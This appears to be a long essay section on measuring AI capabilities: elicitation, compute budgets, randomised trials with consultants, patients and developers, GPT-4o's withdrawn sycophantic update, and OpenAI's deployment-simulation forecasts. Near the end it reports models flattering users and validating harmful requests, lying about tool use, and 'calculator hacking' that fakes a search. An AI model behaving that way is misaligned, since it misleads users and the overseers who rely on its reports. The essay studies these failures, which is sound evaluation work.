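Evidence from real work supports some of this criticism. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), updated in November, estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. A model with an 11-hour horizon on such tasks should complete more than half in both groups. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* concludes from company data of this kind that METR's results greatly overstate what AI can do in practice.

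The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI estimated both the success rates and the human times, and its researchers may give agents different kinds of work than METR does. But the agents' success rate varied by kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code for the systems that serve models, and a time horizon can't show differences that large.

METR published its latest results in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) examines abilities that matter for AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, the new version of METR's time horizon chart includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The longer tasks should make time horizons easier to estimate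 at the top of the scale. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at work that required judgement. METR's staff did not consider any of the evaluations that models designed to be useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### How prompting improved GPT-4

Testers had seen large effects from elicitation well before these models. In *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023), Nori, Lee and colleagues at Microsoft tested their prompting method, Medprompt, on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. GPT-4's score rose from 81.7% with a plain prompt to 90.2% with Medprompt, without further training.

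Medprompt finds practice questions similar to the one GPT-4 has to answer and adds them to the prompt, with worked solutions that GPT-4 wrote itself. GPT-4 then reasons step by step and answers the question several times, with the options in a different order each time. Medprompt uses the most common answer. This reduces errors that depend on where an option appears in the list.

The choice of prompt could change which model looked best. Google's Med-PaLM 2, which had additional medical training, had scored 86.5% on the same benchmark. GPT-4 beat that score with Medprompt but would have fallen short of it with a plain prompt.

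Davidson and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, expressed such gains as the increase in training compute that would have produced the same improvement on a benchmark. Most of the techniques they surveyed were equivalent to using more than five times as much training compute, and some to more than 20 times as much. These techniques included better prompts, tools and a small amount of further training, and they usually cost far less than training a new model. The estimates apply to particular benchmarks, so a technique worth five times the compute in mathematics may do nothing for translation. A test done before release can become out of date without any change to the model if somebody finds a better way to use it.

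Elicitation is still necessary with newer models. In late November 2026, Zvi reviewed GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to GPT-6 Astra, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. He found that it could solve extremely hard problems but often misunderstood what the user wanted, so it was most useful to people who knew how to set up the work. This is one reviewer's judgement of a new model, but it suggests that two competent testers could still get quite different results from it.

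### More attempts and larger budgets

Letting a model try again can also get more from it. By the earlier formula, a 5% chance of success on each attempt gives about a 64% chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts. This is useful only if someone can recognise the success. A programmer can run 20 versions of a program through a set of tests, but a client with 20 different legal opinions still has to work out which one is right.

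Repeated attempts are also not always independent. An average success rate of 5% could mean that the model has a 5% chance on every task, or that it always solves one task in 20 and never solves the rest. Making 20 attempts per task would raise the success rate to 64% in the first case but leave it at 5% in the second. Testers therefore need to run each task several times to predict what further attempts will achieve.

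In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute studied how evaluations are affected by inference compute, the computation a model uses when it answers. They tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, with far larger compute budgets than usual. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many subjects, a typical test stops after about 64,000 tokens. The study allowed 5 million, nearly 80 times as many.

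The experiment also used compaction and let the models submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In one version, the software reported whether each answer was correct, while in the other it confirmed only that it had saved the answer.

Larger budgets substantially improved scores on Humanity's Last Exam, FrontierMath (advanced mathematics), TerminalBench (computer tasks) and cybersecurity tasks, but helped less on some other benchmarks. Newer models usually did better than older ones at large budgets, solving harder tasks and doing so more reliably. A test with a small fixed budget may therefore miss some of the progress from one model to the next, and could miss more as models improve.

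Letting the models submit again improved results on all five benchmarks in the main experiment, while telling them whether an answer was correct helped most on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. Users rarely have an answer key for checking when a model should stop, so most people shouldn't expect the results that models achieved with this feedback. McFadyen and colleagues tested only 12 FrontierMath problems and at most 100 tasks from each of the other main benchmarks, and they caution against comparing their scores directly with published ones.

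Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The Capability Frontier*, asked what a group of models could achieve if the best one answered each question. They ran 21 models ten times on every question in 16 benchmarks. Choosing the ideal model for each question reduced the error rate by an average of 54% compared with the top single model on each benchmark, at the same cost. When they also chose the best answer from several runs, the reduction was 82%.

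These percentages make the gain sound larger than it is. The 54% is an average of the error reductions on individual benchmarks, and on some of them the models made few errors to begin with. For example, accuracy on one version of HumanEval rose from 97.4% to 99.5%, which removed about 80% of the errors. Average accuracy across all the benchmarks rose from 82.4% to 88.8%, so the average error rate fell by 36%. The paper's subtitle says that benchmarks miss 82% of model performance, but the 82% is a percentage of errors.

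The ideal selection also uses information that a user does not have. To choose the best model for a question, the selector has to know how likely each model is to answer it correctly. To choose the best answer afterwards, it needs a judge that never makes a mistake and costs nothing, as Fowler and colleagues acknowledge. Such a judge can make guessing look like ability, because it will find the right answer whenever it appears. A program that picks at random among four options will be right at least once in ten attempts 94% of the time.

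Fowler and colleagues correct for another source of exaggeration. If several equally good models each answer a question ten times, one will probably do best by luck, and choosing a model by those results will overstate its accuracy. They found that this could inflate accuracy by up to 8.7%. Their corrected figures are still an upper limit for a perfect selector. A real one will sometimes choose the wrong model or reject a correct answer, and the benefit to users depends on how often.

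### What a score must state

It is much harder to prove that a model lacks a capability than that it has one, as one ARC-AGI-3 game illustrates. No leading model had got past the first level with the standard harness, so a tester might have concluded that the later levels were beyond them. GPT-5.6 Sol then solved all six levels with OpenAI's settings. That one legitimate success was enough to disprove a conclusion that no number of failures with the standard harness could have confirmed.

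Testers can still gather useful evidence that a model lacks a capability by trying different prompts, tools and harnesses, and by increasing the budget until the score stops rising. If the score is still rising when the test ends, they have not found the limit. Even if it stops rising, the cause may be a time limit or poor handling of long conversations, as McFadyen and colleagues point out. Testers can conclude only that the model failed despite a certain amount of effort, so their report has to describe that effort.

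Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, treats a score as a joint product of the model and the way it was tested. His list of conditions includes the version of the benchmark, the prompts or agent software, the budget, the judge and the date. The results for Astra and Sol suggest a fuller list:

- the exact model and its reasoning effort
- the version of the benchmark and which of its questions the tester used
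- the harness, including its tools and what it lets the model remember
- the budget, the number of attempts and any feedback between them
- who or what judged the answers, and how they counted cheating
- the margin of error and, for a time horizon, the success rate

A score can be misleading if a test condition is left out. After Astra's launch, OpenAI changed Sol's published score on a cybersecurity benchmark from 5.5% to 11.5%. According to TNW, the new figure came from a level of reasoning effort that OpenAI does not sell, so it may be a fair measure of what Sol can do but not of what customers could get from it.

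## Trials in which people worked with the models

Even a complete list of test conditions leaves out the user, who in ordinary use decides what to ask, how much to tell the model and whether to believe the answer. Researchers run randomised trials to find out what difference a model makes to people. They choose at random which participants may use the model. The groups should otherwise be much alike, so a large difference in their results probably comes from the model.

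### Consultants with GPT-4

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. The consultants first did a baseline task without AI, then were randomly assigned to one of three groups: no AI, GPT-4, or GPT-4 with a short introduction to writing prompts. The two GPT-4 groups used the model as it was at the end of April 2023. Good work could count towards the consultants' bonuses.

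About half the consultants developed an idea for a new shoe by completing 18 tasks, such as dividing the market into segments and drafting a press release. The researchers had checked beforehand that GPT-4 could do these kinds of tasks well from simple prompts. The other half worked on a business case and had to tell a chief executive which of the company's brands had the most room to grow. The spreadsheet looked complete, but notes from interviews with company insiders contained details that changed the answer. The researchers and BCG designed the case so that GPT-4 would get it wrong if a consultant simply pasted in the materials.

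| Result | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe tasks: quality, from 1 to 10 | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Shoe tasks: share completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Shoe tasks: minutes to reach the last one | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| Business case: correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| Business case: minutes spent | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Business case: coherence, from 1 to 10 | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |

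With GPT-4, the consultants completed more of the shoe tasks, and did them faster and better. Those who had done worst on the baseline task gained the most. Footwear design experts later marked the answers again, without knowing who had used AI, and found an even larger improvement.

On the business case, consultants with GPT-4 were correct about 19 percentage points less often than those without it. (The paper's abstract gives the drop as 19%, but relative to the control group's 84.5% accuracy it is nearer 23%.) Yet graders who did not know the right answer gave higher marks for coherence to consultants who had used GPT-4, even when the recommendation was wrong. A manager would therefore have found it harder to spot a bad recommendation from its writing.

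The researchers chose a set of tasks to suit GPT-4 and a single task to make it fail, so neither result can be used to estimate how the model would affect a consultant's average week. They acknowledge that having only one task of the second kind is a limitation.

### The jagged frontier

Dell'Acqua and colleagues call the boundary of what AI can help with a "jagged technological frontier". Two tasks that seem equally hard to a person may lie on different sides of it, even within one piece of work. "Jagged" has since become a common description of the models' uneven abilities, but the original claim is just as much about their users, because unevenness does little harm to people who know where a model fails. A consultant who knew that GPT-4 would get the business case wrong could have ignored it and done as well as the control group.

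The consultants' lower accuracy suggests that many of them did not know. They might instead have suspected a problem and accepted a worse answer to save time, but this is unlikely because BCG judges the quality of work delivered by the deadline and does not reward finishing early.

The introduction to prompting did not teach the consultants when to distrust the model. Those who received it did best on the shoe tasks and worst on the business case. The difference between the two GPT-4 groups on the case was significant only at the 10% level, so the introduction may not have worsened their performance.

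### Members of the public with a medical problem

A larger trial led from Oxford tested GPT-4's successor GPT-4o and two other models (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*). The researchers gave 1,298 adults in the UK descriptions of medical problems that could arise at home. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly develops a very severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to choose a course of action on a five-point scale, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and list the conditions they had considered.

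Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each. Four other doctors drew up lists of relevant conditions. Participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which searches the internet. Those in the control group instead used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or their own knowledge.

When the researchers gave the models the scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. They chose the right course of action less often, and even GPT-4o, the best of them, did so only 64.7% of the time.

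People who used the models did much worse than the models alone, which could nearly always name a relevant condition. In each group that used a model, fewer than 34.5% of responses included one. The control group, which used a search engine, had 1.76 times higher odds of naming a relevant condition, which implies that somewhat under half of its responses did. People with and without a model did not differ significantly in choosing the course of action. Overall, 43% of responses on that question were right, compared with 20% for guessing.

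### Where the information was lost

Bean and colleagues searched the conversations for relevant conditions, which shows how much was lost before the model made its suggestions and how much afterwards.

| Relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named by the model when given the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Mentioned by the model in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
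| Named in the participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

For GPT-4o, the share fell by 29 points from the first row to the second, and by at least 31 more from the second to the third. So a model that got every symptom out of its users would have prevented only about half of the loss.

Many participants told the model too little. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations and found that 16 began with a message that left out important information. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model had asked. Doctors learn to interview patients because patients often don't know which symptoms matter, and the researchers think models for the public will need a similar skill.

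The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, but the other was told to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, a model gave Australia's emergency number, although the participants lived in the UK.

Participants then had to choose among the suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant, so they did only slightly better than if they had chosen from the suggestions at random. One participant explained that the AI had "seemed pretty confident".

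### Why exam questions and simulated patients did not predict this

Bean and colleagues compared the results with two cheaper tests. The first used 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, the medical licensing benchmark on which Microsoft had tested its prompting method for GPT-4. The models mostly scored above 60%, roughly the pass mark for people. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a scenario's conditions, but fewer than 20% of the participants using that model got the scenario right.

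A MedQA question gives the facts a doctor needs and asks for one answer from a short list. Participants and models lost information when participants had to decide which symptoms to mention and whether to believe the model's answer. MedQA requires neither decision, so it could hardly have measured the loss.

The researchers also ran a test that seems closer to real use, in which another language model played the patient, was given a scenario and consulted the same three models. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time, both more often than people did. Their choices were also far too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the simulated patient chose the right course of action either in all ten conversations or in none. Real participants facing the same scenario gave a mixture of right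 and wrong answers.

Across scenarios, the simulated results were only weakly related to people's choices of action, and not at all to the conditions they named. These estimates are very uncertain because each model was tested on ten scenarios, and a larger study might find a stronger relationship. But the simulation would still have misled a developer about the size of the problem.

### How people predict where a model will succeed

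The consultants and the patients had to judge an answer that they could not easily check. People usually do this by generalising from answers they have already seen. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people generalise in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* They asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how a model had answered a different question, and asked again. They collected 18,972 such judgements, on questions from MMLU and from a set of harder tasks.

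For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing a model's answer to one did not change people's expectations about the other. Most people, for instance, don't revise their view of a model's arithmetic after it correctly answers a question about a television comedy. The changes that did occur were regular enough that BERT, a small language model from 2018, could predict quite well which pairs would produce them. Wrong answers were more likely to change people's minds than right ones. Seeing a model fail an easy question made people doubt it on harder ones, while seeing it pass an easy question had little effect.

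This way of thinking works for people, whose abilities tend to go together, but it can make a more capable model less accurate in use. Vafa and colleagues describe two models that both answer every arithmetic question correctly. The first can do nothing else, while the second can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user who rightly keeps the first model to arithmetic gets only correct answers. If the user decides the second is good at mathematics and gives it equal numbers of all three kinds of question, a third of its answers are wrong.

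To see whether this happens with real models, Vafa and colleagues scored eight of them with

score = *yb* + *α*(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*)

where *y* is 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and *b* is the probability that a person gives to its being right. They then rescaled the average so that it lies between 0 and 1. The number *α* sets the cost of mistakes. If *α* is 1, it makes sense to use the model whenever *b* is at least 50%, and if *α* is 99, only when *b* is at least 99%.

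GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models, 0.569, when mistakes carried little penalty, but the worst, 0.379, at the 99% threshold. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence. The evidence that GPT-4 ranked last is weak, because all eight scores at that threshold lie between 0.379 and 0.392, they come from only 500 sampled pairs of questions, and the researchers used BERT's predictions of people's beliefs instead of asking people about each model. The low scores are more informative than the ranking. At this threshold the score depends almost entirely on the questions that a model got wrong, and a score near 0.38 means that people gave the model roughly a 62% chance of getting them right. That figure was about the same for the weakest model as for GPT-4.

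Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) found a related mismatch in *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable*, published in *Nature*. People expect a model to fail on tasks they find hard and succeed on tasks they find easy, but the models' errors did not follow this pattern. In *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, a press release on the study from Universitat Politècnica de València, José Hernández-Orallo, one of the researchers, calls this one of the main concerns about the models' reliability. If a model can solve hard problems and still fail easy ones, users have to check its answers at every level of difficulty.

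Having people check the models' answers may not help much either. In AlphaGalileo's copy of the release, Schellaert said that people rely too much on models and fail to recognise wrong answers at various levels of difficulty. The researchers also published dozens of examples in which later models, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, failed on easy tasks or attempted ones beyond their ability instead of declining. Like the demonstrations discussed earlier, these examples show that such failures happen but not how often.

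### Developers who felt faster

A trial by METR also casts doubt on whether experience with a model helps people to judge it. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, and two Claude models.

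Tasks took 19% longer when the developers were allowed to use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had predicted that AI would cut the time per task by 24%, and after the trial they still believed that it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of nearly 40%.

The result applies to developers who knew large, mature projects very well, and only 44% of them had used Cursor before. METR (2025) worried that readers would take it to mean that AI tools were useless, particularly because it had recently found that AI systems could complete tasks that take people one to two hours. Both findings can be true. METR's tests measured whether a model could finish a self-contained task that software could score. The developers needed code that others on the project would accept, and they could often write it quickly themselves.

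METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut the time per task by 18% for ten developers from the original trial and by 4% for 47 new ones. Both confidence intervals extend to a 9% increase in task time, so neither result rules out a slowdown. The estimates probably understate the time saved, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, presumably those where it would have helped most. Some also ran several AI agents at once and found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

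METR thinks AI probably makes these developers faster now, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) makes a slightly stronger claim, that the data suggest a "material acceleration", but repeats that the method has become unreliable.

### Novices in a laboratory

Leading models do better than experts on some written tests of biology, and governments and AI companies worry that these models could help an untrained person make a virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, February 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to work alone on five tasks that together imitate such a project. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models of mid-2025, with the filters that block dangerous biology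 questions switched off.

Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). With so few successes, the size of the effect is very uncertain. The confidence interval runs from a reduction of about three-quarters to an increase of more than two and a half times.

On measures of partial progress, people with models were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Of those with models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. An analysis that pooled all the tasks, which the researchers planned only after seeing the data, estimated that the success rate on a typical task was about 1.4 times as high with models as without them, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The main result doesn't show that the models were no help, but they helped far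 less than their test scores might have suggested.

The participants' reports suggest some reasons. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often got DNA sequences and reagents wrong. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful source, presumably because a video can show how to handle equipment. Over the trial, people with models came to see them as less helpful, while people without them became more convinced that a model would have helped.

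### Trials with large gains, and trials of old models

Other trials have found much larger benefits. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered biology questions and wrote code on a computer, and access to models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure appears to be an odds ratio, and accuracy itself rose about 3.5-fold. A novice at a computer can paste a question into a model and copy out the answer, while a novice in a laboratory has to notice that the cells look unhealthy before asking why, and then act on the answer by hand.

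Becker and colleagues list earlier trials in which AI made programmers 21% or 56% faster, but object that the tasks were artificial. In the trial with the 56% gain, programmers wrote a basic web server, which resembles much of the code in the models' training data. Studies of real programming work found increases of 14% to 51%, but they used measures such as lines of code, which AI can raise without more work getting done. These are reasonable objections to applying the numbers to experienced developers, though many people do have to write simple programs from scratch. The BCG trial found both a large gain and a large loss among colleagues at one firm, so differences in the tasks can easily explain why trials get different results.

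The trials give limited support to another reply, that people learn to use the models better. The BCG introduction to prompting improved performance on the shoe tasks but not the judgement required by the business case. In the laboratory trial, neither previous experience with language models nor heavier use of them clearly predicted success at growing cells. The better results in METR's second trial could come from practice, but the tools had also improved, and the trial cannot separate the two effects.

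The age of the models is a more serious problem. Bean and colleagues finished collecting data in October 2024, but *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* didn't come out until February 2026. Hong and colleagues took about six months to publish. The BCG researchers released a first version within five months of the GPT-4 version they tested. Their journal article appeared in March 2026 (Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute, 2026), the month OpenAI had planned to shut down the launch version of GPT-4. Becker and colleagues published in about a month, yet newer tools still seem to have made their main result out of date within a year.

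Some findings depend more than others on the age of the model. A newer model would probably get the BCG case right, so the 19-point loss probably applies only to older models. But better medical knowledge in the model would not have helped the participants who left out a symptom or ignored a correct suggestion. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on benchmarks but thought it unclear whether the public would benefit.

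### What a control group adds

A benchmark has no control group, so it can show that a model names the right condition 95% of the time, but not that people would have done better with a search engine. Developers cannot get this information by asking users either, since the programmers in METR's trial misjudged even the direction of the effect. A trial measures the difference directly, and its results reflect both the errors people catch and those they miss. Statistical methods that predict one benchmark score from others cannot replace trials, because they use no data on what people do with the answers.

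A trial can cover only a few tasks and one or two generations of models, and it depends on people who are willing to work without AI, who are becoming harder to find. METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, and fixed tasks that developers cannot withhold. It could also randomly assign each developer to use AI for all tasks or none. Developers would then have less reason to avoid submitting tasks they don't want to do without AI, but those who rely on AI most would be even less willing to sign up.

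## The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025

GPT-4o, one of the models in the Oxford medical trial, kept changing after its release. By early May 2025, a year after launch, OpenAI had made five major updates to the version in ChatGPT, all under the same name. It released one update on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. At the time, about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

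OpenAI gave two accounts of what happened. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, came out on 29 April and is short. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed three days later and explains how the company trains and tests its updates.

### What the update changed

OpenAI updates a model by giving it more post-training. In one stage, several reward signals score the model's answers, and training favours the kinds that score highly. The signals reflect such things as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer an answer because it agrees with them, so this signal probably rewarded agreement.

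OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

An invented example shows how changes that are harmless on their own can add up. Suppose a frank answer scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0.5 on user feedback, a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 1.0, and feedback makes up 35% of the total score. After a change that raises this share to 40%, the frank answer still leads by 0.80 to 0.76. A second change, to 45%, puts the flattering answer ahead by 0.780 to 0.775, and training then favours flattery.

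OpenAI acknowledged that, besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI, describes a case reported by Bloomberg in which ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger pangs and dizziness at the request of a user who was pretending to have an eating disorder.

OpenAI monitored the update for two days and concluded by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

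### Good results and a bad feeling

The update did well in most of OpenAI's checks before release. Its results generally looked good on offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of prompts covering subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality. Users also seemed to like it in A/B tests, which give a small share of users the new version and compare their reactions with other users'. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk and were researching related problems such as emotional reliance.

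The only warning came from expert testers, who talk to each new model before launch in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Some of them said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed this impression against good test results and satisfied users and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The A/B tests had real users asking their own questions, so unrealistic prompts cannot explain why the tests failed. They failed because OpenAI measured approval, and people may approve of an answer because it is useful or because it flatters them. OpenAI had also trained the update partly on thumbs-up ratings, so it was judging the model by much the same evidence that had helped make it worse.

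OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but reporters later challenged this. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarises a New York Times investigation, reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found the version too "sycophantic" and warned against releasing it. Managers approved it anyway because users came back more often. The Times interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, according to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. The two accounts disagree about how clear the warning was, but in both, OpenAI gave more weight to users' reactions than to its own experts.

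The Decoder reports that the March version, which OpenAI restored after withdrawing the update, also had sycophancy problems. The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. Those cases were not limited to the few days of the April update, so they don't measure the harm it did.

OpenAI then promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was an expert's impression and the A/B tests looked good. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, let volunteers try certain models early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected people to notice little difference.

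### The earlier dispute over GPT-4

Two years earlier, many users had become convinced that GPT-4 was getting worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) seemed to confirm this. It compared the March and June 2023 versions on the same tasks and found that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. On 50 easy programming problems, the share of its programs that LeetCode accepted as written fell from 52% to 10%.

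Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, replied that GPT-4's behaviour had changed but that the study contained no evidence of lost capability. All 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a model could score 100% by always answering yes. When Narayanan and Kapoor tested 500 numbers that were not prime, the March version called nearly all of them prime, while the June version nearly always answered that a number was not prime. The apparent collapse in mathematics was mostly a change in the model's default guess. Neither version usually did the necessary divisions. The March version listed the divisors it needed to check, then asserted that none of them divided the number.

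Chen and colleagues added non-prime numbers in a revised version of their paper and still found a drop in accuracy, from 84.0% to 51.1%. A model that always answered "prime" would score 50% on an even mix, so the March version cannot have been doing that throughout. Narayanan and Kapoor found no difference in ability, possibly because they had left out numbers with a factor below 30, which are easier to recognize as non-prime.

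The revised edition still supports their broader point. LeetCode could not run the June version's programs because of the formatting marks around them. Once Chen and colleagues removed the marks, the June version solved 70% of the problems and the March version 52%. In another test, they asked for answers in square brackets, and the share that followed the instruction exactly fell from 99.5% to 0.5%. The June version used the brackets but capitalised the first letter of the answer.

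Step-by-step reasoning changed in a similar way. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 to count "happy numbers", which reach 1 if one repeatedly adds up the squares of their digits. When they asked it to reason step by step, its accuracy fell from 83.6% in March to 35.2% in June. Without that request, accuracy rose from 27.0% to 32.0%, so by June the request helped little. They attribute much of the change across their tasks to GPT-4 following instructions less well.

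The June version was not necessarily worse overall. When a program used GPT-4 to answer questions by searching Wikipedia, the success rate rose from 1.2% with the March version to 37.8% with the June version, partly because the program could not read the format of the March version's answers. The June version also answered fewer of the questions that OpenAI wanted it to refuse. Zou told Scientific American, in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, that it was very difficult to say whether GPT-4 was getting better or worse in general.

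Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a company whose software stops working has little reason to care whether GPT-4 lost an ability or just changed its formatting. But the distinction affects what the company should do next, because a new prompt can often restore an old behaviour but cannot supply a missing ability.

Capabilities and propensities also need different tests. One clear success may be enough to show a capability, but to measure a propensity, the tester has to count how often the model does something, without coaxing it, in response to the prompts people really send. The sycophantic GPT-4o could presumably still find the flaws in a bad business plan if someone insisted, but it was less likely to mention them, and a mathematics or coding score would not reveal that.

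One part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is out of date. They expected capabilities to stay much the same between updates because models acquire them in pre-training, which developers do not repeat. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements in capability now increasingly come from training after pre-training, so an update today may well change a model's capabilities as well as its behavior.

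### Real prompts and rare faults

After the GPT-4o episode, a developer could test for sycophancy, but not for faults that nobody had thought of. Test prompts also differ from real ones. Developers often write them for a known problem or choose them because an earlier model handled them badly, while users bring long conversations, saved memories and private worries. OpenAI admitted that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier and had not made a main focus of its safety work.

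Some faults are also too rare for a test of ordinary size. If a fault occurs in 1 of every 10,000 conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in 1,000 test prompts is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

or about one in ten. If people have a million conversations a day, the same fault appears about 100 times a day. The developer would need about 30,000 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing it even once. A clean result is also weak evidence of safety, since finding no faults in 1,000 prompts is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate of up to 3 in 1,000, or 3,000 faults a day. All of this assumes that the test prompts resemble real ones and that the tester recognises the fault on sight.

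GPT-4o's flattery was common enough that users noticed it within days, so even a short test would probably have found it if anyone had written one. Sample size matters more for detecting the most harmful replies, such as encouraging someone to go hungry, because these may occur only when an overly agreeable model talks to an unusual user.

### Simulating a release with old conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes a method OpenAI published in June 2026 that uses large numbers of real prompts. Suppose someone has sent four messages to GPT-5.2 in ChatGPT. The software picks one at random, say the third, and keeps the conversation up to and including that message. It deletes everything after that, and the unreleased GPT-5.4 writes a new reply.

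The researchers repeat this for a large random sample of conversations, after removing details that identify the users. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, checks each new reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or lying about the results of a web search. An automated audit also looks for kinds that aren't on the list. The share of replies that show each kind of misbehaviour is the forecast for the new model. After release, the researchers apply the same checks to real conversations and compare the rates with the forecasts. These forecasts of behaviour use the finished model, whereas forecasts of capability, like the one OpenAI made while training GPT-4, extrapolate from smaller models.

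The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Inventing facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
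| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast across several releases was off by a factor of 1.5. Some forecasts were very good, such as the correct prediction that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools about three times as often as GPT-5.2. Others would have misled OpenAI. Emotional reliance, one of the listed faults closest to GPT-4o's problem, was forecast to become slightly less common but more than doubled. The largest error, a factor of 21, was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do a calculation while behaving as if it had searched for something.

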